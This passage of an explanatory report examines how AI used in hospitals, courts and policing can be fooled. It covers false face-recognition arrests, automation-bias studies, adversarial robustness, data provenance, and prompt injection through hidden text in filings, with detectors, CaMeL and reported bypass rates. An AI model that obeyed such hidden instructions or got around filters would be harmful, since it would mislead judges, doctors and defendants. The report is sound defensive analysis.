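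Even so, Interpol has recently relaxed the extra checks it placed on Russia in 2022, according to Disclose. An internal memo from January 2025 had still described "flagrant violations" by Moscow. Interpol did not respond to Disclose's request for comment on this. *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) reports that Interpol's members changed both its data rules and the commission's statute in November 2025. Three months later, *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), from the defence lawyers of the European Criminal Bar Association, proposed further reforms.

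### Evidence planted by hackers

The Bhima Koregaon case in India is the nearest precedent for a state planting false data by hacking, although nobody has proved that the state was responsible. It did not involve an automated decision.

Violence broke out in January 2018 at Bhima Koregaon, a village near Pune, around a commemoration by Dalits, who are at the bottom of the Hindu caste system. The authorities later arrested 16 activists, lawyers and academics, and accused them of links to a banned Maoist party. The evidence included letters on the laptop of one of those arrested, Rona Wilson. One letter discussed killing the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

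Wilson's lawyers gave a copy of the laptop's disk to Arsenal Consulting, an American forensics company. It reported in February 2021 that a hacker had controlled the laptop for 22 months using NetWire, a commercially available remote-access program, and had put the letters in a hidden folder. Arsenal found no sign that anyone had opened the letters on that computer. It later reported that files had been planted in a similar way on the computers of two other defendants, the lawyer Surendra Gadling and the Jesuit priest Stan Swamy, who died in custody in 2021 aged 84.

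India's National Investigation Agency disputes this. It says an official Indian laboratory examined the devices and found no malware, and it objects to defendants relying on a private report that is not part of the prosecution's case. Arsenal did not name the hacker. In 2022 researchers at the security company SentinelOne linked some of the defendants' hacked email accounts to a police official in Pune. This is the strongest public evidence of state involvement, but it does not prove that he or his force planted the letters. The trial had not begun by January 2025, when the Bombay High Court granted Wilson bail after more than six years in jail.

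People read and interpreted these letters. A hacker with the same access could plant a photograph or a list of contacts that police software would later search, and the software might then connect the laptop's owner to strangers' crimes. The forgery might also be harder to expose in a police database than on a laptop. Arsenal could look for traces of the hacker because the defence had a copy of the whole disk, but the police would control both the database and its logs.

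## Would doctors, judges and officers notice?

Hospitals, courts and police forces protect against false outputs in much the same way, by having a person check each one before anyone acts on it. People sometimes notice a problem, like the court worker in Connecticut who wondered about the blank gaps in a motion. But the radiologists in the CT-GAN experiment misdiagnosed most of the altered scans even after a warning.

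Accidental errors give some idea of how far a deliberate one would get before someone noticed it. An officer who receives a false face match can't tell whether someone caused it on purpose, so he will probably treat it the same way whether or not they did.

### Three arrests

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through face recognition software. It returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

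Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) describes how West Fargo passed the lead to Fargo, where a detective compared the banks' surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph. Officers arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting, and she spent more than five months in custody in two states. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that her lawyer then obtained bank records showing her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve. The false match may not explain all of her time in custody, because Gulf News reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations.

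The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance pictures of the thief as well as the photograph on the fake card. As Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later pointed out, the photograph on a fake card may not show the person carrying it. Public accounts don't establish whose face was on this card. If the thief used a picture of Lipps, the software identified her correctly, but the police were wrong to conclude that she was the thief. Someone could frame an enemy the same way, by using the enemy's picture on a fake card.

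In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a stolen car from a stranger in a car park. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that investigators ran surveillance footage through face recognition software, which rated Jalil Richardson an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

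Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, spent only a night in jail, but his case has the fullest public account of how the checks failed. The account comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit that the ACLU helped him bring. No court has tested its allegations.

In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed the surveillance footage on the restaurant's computer screen, and the sheriff's office apparently used those photographs for its face recognition search. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. A sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". Nobody seems to have told the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, that a similarity score of 93%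 is not a 93% chance that two pictures show the same person.

The restaurant's manager had told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon told O'Connell by telephone that he had never visited the town and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell then asked for number plate records, and no reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the date of the incident. That is weak evidence by itself, since a driver can miss every reader or borrow a car, but like the other details, it suggested that Dillon was the wrong man. According to the complaint, O'Connell left all of this out of his warrant application. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024.

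### Why the line-up was no confirmation

O'Connell's application also included a second piece of evidence. A colleague had shown the manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was "100%" sure the man was Dillon. Investigators in the Richardson case also showed a photo line-up to the witness and his brother. To a judge, a face match and an eyewitness look like two sources that agree.

The complaint explains why they are closer to one. When a face search returns an innocent person, he will usually look like the culprit. Police then surround his picture with "fillers", photographs of people they know to be innocent and have chosen for their resemblance to him. He is therefore likely to be the closest match to the culprit in the line-up, and an honest witness with an imperfect memory will tend to pick him.

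Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that detectives think a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that witnesses pick a true culprit 80% of the time. If the detectives found the suspect because he had pawned a stolen watch, he would have no special resemblance to the culprit if he were innocent, and a witness might pick him 10% of the time. Being picked then raises the probability of guilt from 50% to

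0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%.

If a face search produced him, a witness might pick him 60% of the time even though he was innocent. The probability then rises only to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%.

The witness in the second case is just as sincere and may feel just as certain. According to the complaint, a witness picked the innocent lookalike from a photo line-up in more than half of the known American wrongful arrests that followed a false match.

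An officer's own comparison of two photographs has the same weakness, because the software selected the person for the same resemblance the officer is judging. People are also not very good at comparing faces. The complaint cites simulated searches in which even professional facial examiners made errors about 30% of the time.

### How many cases, and what police say about them

On 10 June 2026, the ACLU reported that 15 people in the United States were known to have suffered such an arrest (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). By late September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, said there were at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report.

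This count proves that false matches can get past human review, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The number is small compared with the number of searches, which exceeds 8,000 a month in the Florida system that returned Dillon's name. But a case is counted only if someone discovers the error and makes it public, which can take years. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, arrested in June 2021, and the public learned of it in April 2026. Someone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail might never appear in the count.

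The police forces mostly defend the software or their use of it. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said it was wrong to assume that face recognition was "the deciding factor" in Richardson's arrest, although Reason found no other investigative step besides the line-up. Sheriff T.K. Waters had said of the Dillon case that if anyone brought him a face match as their only grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. Jacksonville Beach does not comment on pending lawsuits, according to Orlando Weekly's *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI*.

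Detroit's police chief similarly blamed investigative lapses, not the software, after his officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking in 2023 (Michigan Public, 2023). He may have been right, but that would mean his officers failed to catch the software's mistake.

Fargo police first said they had used the right safeguards, but a week later, on 24 March 2026, their chief, Zibolski, admitted mistakes and apologised, according to Ratanpal (2026) in MPR News. Six days later, Reason reported that the police refused to apologise. A commander now reviews and tracks each search, and the department accepts only searches by state or federal bodies, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026).

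Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September. They replied that the arrest may have been wrong but broke no law, and that investigators had not relied on face recognition alone. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that they also admitted the department had no written policy on face recognition and gave no training in it. By 2 December the city had asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

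### The Kentucky ruling

A federal judge in Kentucky has taken a stricter view of what an officer must do. In August 2024 a man with a fake Texas driving licence tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in the town of Florence. A detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a clear surveillance picture through face recognition software and identified the man as Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* (roughly, "Don't let the algorithm land you in jail") reports that Osorio looked little like the suspect, apart from being a Black man with facial hair. It also reports that he was arrested in Florida in January 2025. He spent about two weeks in custody, and a grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May because he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

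Osorio sued Kilmer, and on 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He compared unquestioning trust in face recognition to trust in a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, though he accepted that the software is probably more reliable. Kilmer had cited an earlier case in which an officer did not have to verify information from an FBI file. Meredith answered that failing to check the FBI's work is different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI's conclusion.

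Kilmer had asked Meredith to decide the case on the written pleadings alone, a stage at which a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Meredith refused, so the lawsuit goes on. He also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they broke clearly established law. He said Kilmer might still get it if the evidence turned out differently. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that he did what Osorio alleges. Meredith gave him 14 days to answer the amended complaint and set a hearing on the timetable for 19 November.

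The facts were also unusually favourable to Osorio. On his account, the detective had no evidence except the software's answer, and the two men plainly looked different. A line-up could make such a case harder to win, because the officer could present it as corroboration. The victim of the Detroit carjacking had picked Woodruff from a line-up, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled against Woodruff in its *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*. Dillon's lawsuit may force a court to decide whether a line-up built around a software match counts as corroboration.

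When Kilmer sought the warrant, he told the court only that he had found Osorio's photograph with "investigative tools". A judge who reads that can't question the software because she doesn't know anyone used it. Police in Cleveland, Ohio, also applied for a warrant in a murder case without disclosing that they had used a face search, or that the software had returned people other than their suspect. The trial judge threw out the evidence and prosecutors appealed, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*.

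### Experiments with wrong advice

Unlike court cases, experiments can separate the software's influence from carelessness or a wish to close a file, because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers made 12 of these suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at about 82% and 45%, but even they chose the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists saw only the images, without the rest of the patient's file, so doctors in a real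 clinic might do better.

Doctors trained to use AI still seem to be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases with advice from a language model, and for one group the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the group given sound advice. The trial was small and released as a preprint, and doctors may be more careful with real patients.

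Whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement may matter more than training. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. That is far less than the drop among the mammogram readers. One plausible reason is that the pathologists had already committed to an answer, but the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

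In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to judge whether defendants were guilty, and showed them the software's advice either before or after they made up their own minds. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it first. A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch a manipulated output could therefore hide the software's answer until they have recorded their own. This takes longer, and hospitals often buy the software to save time.

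### Do judges follow the score?

Evidence from a real court looks more reassuring. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, the bail score also used in New Mexico. The judge received the score in some cases, chosen at random. Across 1,891 first arrests, receiving the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky.

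A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024), found that the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would have made them worse. These results count against the idea that judges simply follow the score.

The Dane County results don't show that judges would notice a false score, because nobody falsified the scores there. The small effect could mean that the judge gave the score little weight, in which case a forged one would do little harm. It could also mean that the judge's decisions usually matched the score because both were based on the same criminal history. An attacker who changed that history would then distort the score and mislead the judge, who would take the score as support for her own reading of the file. The trial also covered only one county, and judges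 elsewhere may rely on the score more.

The mammogram readers and the Wisconsin judge also faced different tasks. A radiologist rating an image has little other than the image and the machine's suggestion. A judge at a bail hearing sees the charge and the record and hears from lawyers on both sides. People probably rely less on a machine when they have their own information, so review would be strongest in those cases.

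### When a check works

A reviewer is likely to catch a false output if she has evidence that does not depend on it, time to examine that evidence, and the authority to disagree.

Independent evidence cleared Lipps and Osorio, and it should have cleared Richardson much sooner. Bank records and time cards are useful because they don't depend on a person's appearance. They existed before the arrests, so investigators could have asked for them. Lipps's own lawyer obtained hers after she had spent months in jail.

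A deliberate false match would probably be harder to disprove. These accidental matches pointed to people hundreds of miles from the crime, because the software searched huge galleries regardless of where people lived. Somebody framing a neighbour could choose a night when he was at home alone, with no time card to clear him. The known cases may therefore overstate how well human review would work against an attacker. If an attacker has removed a tumour from a scan, doctors may not look for independent evidence. At a bail hearing, the defendant's memory may be the only source outside the database.

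Having more time helps only if people use it. According to the complaint, O'Connell's file on Dillon had no entries for more than six months before he applied for the warrant. More often, people have too little time. When Rosbach and colleagues put pathologists under time pressure, the pathologists did not follow wrong advice more often, but their mistakes seemed to become larger.

The authority to disagree with a system may be the easiest condition to overlook. In September 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, told police that its face recognition system had identified Jason Killinger as a man it had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. The arresting officer, a rookie, phoned his sergeant about the mismatch, and the sergeant told him to make the arrest and check fingerprints afterwards,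 according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer explained away the licence, which was independent evidence against the match, by suspecting that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's licensing department. The officer has since testified that the arrest should never have happened.

Detective Monique Sheahan noticed the error on a second review, after a lawyer in the city prosecutor's office could not confirm the match and asked her to look into it. She watched body-camera footage of the banned man and saw that he was not the man who had been arrested. Court records show that she was then told not to write a report, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

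In the Lipps case, the West Fargo police had the same match as the Fargo police. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that, according to her lawsuit, a West Fargo investigator considered her as a suspect but declined to seek a warrant. If that is right, a careful officer did catch the error, but his decision applied only to his own department, and the lead had already gone to Fargo.

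## Which technical and legal defences work?

Because human reviewers often miss a false output, hospitals, courts and police forces also need defences that act earlier. Most of these defences address only one kind of attack.

| Defence | Attack it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Adversarial examples similar to those used in training | Unfamiliar alterations, backdoors |
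| Randomised smoothing | Any change to an image below a calculated size | Larger changes, such as a planted tumour |
| Signing scans at the machine | Changes made after the scan leaves the scanner | The wrong patient in the scanner |
| Logging and signing records | Secret changes to a database | Lies by people with the right to make entries |
| Comparing the visible page with the extracted text | Hidden instructions | Instructions and falsehoods in plain view |
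| Limiting what a model may do | Unauthorised actions, such as sending out files | A false summary or draft |

### Training a model on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while building it. For each training scan, software searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer for the altered scan too.

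The linear classifier described earlier shows why adversarial training helps. The larger its weights, the more an attacker can shift its score, so training against the worst alteration tends to keep the weights small. The attack in that example lowered the score from 0.5 to −0.5. If training cut the average absolute weight from 0.01 to 0.004 and the unaltered scan still scored 0.5, the same attack would lower the score only to 0.1, and the software would still flag the tumour. But smaller weights also make the model less sensitive to faint, real patterns, so adversarial training often reduces accuracy on unaltered scans.

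Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call adversarial training the most successful defence supported by experiments rather than proof. They add that a good test result shows only that one attack failed. Researchers have broken many other defences of this type with stronger attacks. If a supplier says that a model survived testing, a hospital should therefore ask whether the testers designed their attacks for that model.

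### A guarantee against small changes

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that no alteration smaller than a certain size, the certified radius *R*, can change that answer:

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1. On a noisy copy, the classifier gives its most common answer with probability *p*A and the runner-up with probability *p*B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal distribution, or bell curve. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28.

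If σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, then

*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

To measure an alteration against this radius, one squares the change to each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two possible answers. An alteration of size *d* moves the cloud of noisy copies by a distance *d*. Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier that this shift would affect most, among all those that gave the original answer on 90% of copies. It separates the two answers with a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. For this classifier, the share of copies with the original answer falls to Φ(1.28 − *d*/σ), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. The share stays above one half as long as *d* is less than 1.28σ, which is 0.64 when σ is 0.5. Any other classifier with the same 90% does at least as well,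 so the guarantee holds even for a deep network that nobody fully understands.

Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a neural network, so the software has to estimate it from a large sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower figure. This leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The software also has to run the model many times for each scan.

A radius of 0.64 is too small to cover the earlier attack, which changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each and so had a size of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.0. With the same noise, the classifier would have to give the same answer on about 97.7% of copies to reach a radius of 1.0.

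A planted tumour is a much larger change. If it alters 100 pixels by half the brightness range, its size is 0.5 × √100 = 5. Certifying that radius with *p*A = 0.9 would take noise with a standard deviation of 3.9, nearly four times the full brightness range, which would obscure the scan. Enlarging the certified radius would be the wrong remedy anyway, because a classifier should change its answer when a tumour appears in the image. A classifier that detects a forged tumour is working correctly on a false image. Similarly, a risk score must respond to prior convictions to be useful, so it can't ignore a forged one in a defendant's file.

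Smoothing also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures in 1,000 categories. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered pictures, and on 49% it was provably right despite any change of size up to 0.5. With σ = 1.0, it was right on 44%, and the guarantee extended to changes of size 3.0 on only 12%. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that combining smoothing with adversarial training extended the guarantee to larger changes. High-resolution images can tolerate more noise, but a faint early tumour would probably disappear in it sooner than the outline of a dog.

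### Proving where data came from

Provenance, a verifiable history of where data came from and who changed it, can expose forgeries that a robust model can't. A scanner can sign each finished image with a secret key that never leaves the machine, and any workstation can later check whether even one pixel has changed. Such a signature would have exposed tampering by the CT-GAN team's small computer, which sat between the scanner and the hospital network.

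The workstation has to check the signature before the radiologist reads the scan. Hospitals legitimately compress images, adjust their contrast and remove patients' names, and each of these changes breaks the original signature. The archive would therefore need to keep the signed original, and each program that changes the image would have to sign its own version and identify the one it started from. The hospital also needs a rule for failed checks, because a stroke patient may not have time for a second scan. If expired keys keep setting off warnings, staff will learn to ignore the warnings.

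A database can keep a log that nobody can rewrite undetected. Each entry records who made a change, when, and the old and new values, along with a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks its link with the next one. An administrator could repair the chain by recalculating every later hash. A court could expose this by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider, such as the public defender's office, because a rewritten log would not match the outsider's copy.

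A bail tool could check this history before calculating a score, and count a conviction only if a court had signed the judgment behind it. The false prior record in the earlier example would fail this check. Deleting a real conviction would leave a trace in the log. Older records are harder to verify because courts hold decades of unsigned convictions. Accepting them all would let an attacker backdate a forgery, but the tool would miss real convictions if it rejected them.

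A signature proves who made an entry and that it has not changed since, but it doesn't stop that person from entering false data. The Los Angeles officers' false gang cards would have carried valid signatures, and so would an unfounded robbery charge that a San Francisco officer gave to a booking deputy. If a man sends his sick brother to be scanned in his place, the signature on the scan will be valid even though the lungs are his brother's.

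A log can still help once other evidence, such as the body-camera footage in Los Angeles, has exposed a lie. With a reliable log, investigators can find every other entry by the same officer, and he can't claim that a colleague changed the card later.

### Comparing the page with the text

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that finds hidden instructions by comparing the visible page with the text stored in the file. The tool extracts each block of text and looks for passages that resemble known instructions to AI. When it finds one, it makes a picture of that part of the page and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images. Words that are in the file but not in the picture must be hidden. The method therefore doesn't depend on how the text was hidden, whether by white text, a tiny font or placement beyond the edge of the page.

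The tool found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, mostly CVs and academic papers. It also raised three false alarms among 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference. The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well the tool works, because Murray found most of the documents by searching the web for well-known phrases, several of which are also on the tool's list of suspicious phrases. The tool might miss a hidden passage written to look like testimony, such as the one that worked on the legal assistant Vincent.

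In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested detectors on PDFs they had generated themselves. Their own detector, which examines the file's structure as well as its text, caught 971 of 973 files with hidden instructions but wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. PromptGuard, a filter from Meta, caught about a quarter of the files with hidden instructions. It received only the extracted text, which doesn't show whether any of it was invisible in the PDF.

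The structural detector did badly on some hiding methods it wasn't trained on. When the instruction was spelled out as an acrostic, the detector rated the tampered file as more suspicious than the matching harmless file only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

False alarms matter because hidden instructions are presumably rare. If a court received 10,000 filings and ten contained hidden instructions, staff would examine about 400 false alarms to find those ten at the rate Thienpreecha and Subramanian measured. At Murray's rate there would be about nine false alarms, although the two tools were tested on different documents and Murray's might miss more hidden instructions. Murray's tool took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop, so 10,000 papers of that length would take about 190 hours.

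A simpler option is to give the model only the text that OCR reads from an image of each page. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* says that the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, works this way and that invisible text never reaches the AI. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and OCR can pick up text that people would miss. Murray found that his OCR software could read almost-white text on a white page, and he had to blur faint areas to stop it. Dropping the hidden text would also leave a judge unaware that somebody had tried to manipulate the court.

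None of these methods stops an instruction in ordinary black type on page 212 of a 300-page filing.

### Separating instructions from data

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers largely solved this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that this solution may never work for language models, because they make no inherent distinction between instructions and data. He thinks that marking a document as data, or training the model to give it less authority, makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

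He recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code outside the model. He likes the rule that a model reading somebody's material should have no more privileges than that person. A model reading a litigant's brief could then do only what the litigant may do, so it could not open sealed files or edit the docket.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models to separate instructions from data. Suppose a clerk asks it to summarise a brief and email the summary to the judge. One model receives only the clerk's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the brief but can't send emails or use other tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules. If text hidden in the brief supplies a different email address, the program blocks the message. In AgentDojo,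 a test for AI agents, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

But the second model writes the summary, and a hidden instruction could still make it leave out the overtime sheets. CaMeL would then deliver a false summary to the correct judge. In courts and hospitals, a misleading summary can do as much harm as a stolen file.

### How well the defences hold

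Published defences have mostly failed against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was a filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attacker was trying to extract secrets, and a filter can search an answer for a known password. But no simple program can detect a wrong diagnosis or a witness missing from a summary.

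The developers' own figures have improved, though they vary greatly with the setting. The technology site VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts got through 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

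In May, according to VentureBeat, attacks on the Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic had earlier published a rate of 8.0% for the older Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The later attacks were probably harder to resist, since newer models did better than older ones against the same attacks.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

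That is real progress, but a court deals with many litigants. If 100 of them each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Most litigants are less skilled than Gray Swan's attackers, and they can't watch how the court's software responds and try again. But a litigant who bought the same software could practise on it beforehand.

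### Legal duties in Europe and on medical devices

Technical defences work only if someone installs them, and suppliers have little reason to pay for them when an attack would harm patients or defendants rather than the supplier. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, summarising the 2019 *Science* article on adversarial attacks in medicine, says purely technical solutions will not be enough for the foreseeable future.

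The European Union's AI Act classes many AI systems used in medicine, courts and policing as high-risk. They include software that estimates a suspect's risk of reoffending, identifies people remotely from their faces or helps judges interpret facts and law, as well as AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not mention prompt injection, but the last category seems broad enough to cover it.

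Article 15 is mainly about attacks by "unauthorised third parties", such as a hacker or a litigant who uses white text. A police officer who enters a false gang label is not an unauthorised third party, because the officer is allowed to use the system. Neither is a government that points its cameras at protesters, because it operates the system. Makers also have to decide what counts as appropriate. A hospital could reasonably argue that a classifier with no certificate is more appropriate than one that loses many correct diagnoses to smoothing.

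In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most police and court systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Other laws on data protection and device safety apply in the meantime.

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies seeking authorisation for an internet-capable medical device to show the FDA how they will find and fix security flaws. They must also supply security updates and a list of the device's software components. The list helps a hospital find out quickly whether a flaw in a shared component affects its scanners.

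Section 524B applies to manufacturers when they submit new applications, not to devices already on the market. Congress wrote it to address intruders and faulty software, so a company could comply and still sell a classifier that a few altered pixels can fool. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked makers of AI devices to consider data poisoning and inputs crafted to evade a model, but guidance is not binding. Court risk scores and police face searches are not medical devices, so section 524B does not cover them.

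### The stalled American rule on machine evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness to use sufficient facts and reliable methods, and to apply those methods reliably to the case. It is unclear whether the rule applies when a party presents AI output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a face match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, has proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standards as an expert's testimony.

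The committee released a draft rule for public comment in August 2025. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice feared the rule would burden routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford the experts it would require. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on experts cover complex computer analysis. On the other side, Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

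On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It produced a revised version that covers only AI, ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably, and requires notice to the other side. Notice could matter most to defendants, who often don't know that police used a face search. But the committee planned more study, including a conference with technical experts that LexVisio dates to 15 October. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (undated) describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

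Even if adopted, Rule 707 would not cover most of the decisions an attacker would want to influence. The federal rules of evidence generally do not apply to arrest warrants, bail hearings or sentencing, and state courts have their own rules. Rule 707 would therefore not have kept the false matches against Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon out of the applications for their arrest.

It would also do little about a forged picture, since even a reliable system would match the face the forger put there. A separate proposal, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. According to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*, a party who first showed signs that evidence was fabricated could make the other side prove it was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not released that proposal for public comment either. In a survey the committee considered, 15 judges said they had encountered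 deepfake issues.

### Leaving some decisions to people

David C writes that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the risk of prompt injection that remains after every precaution. Ferris and Lyall go further and want automated systems in policing and criminal justice prohibited.

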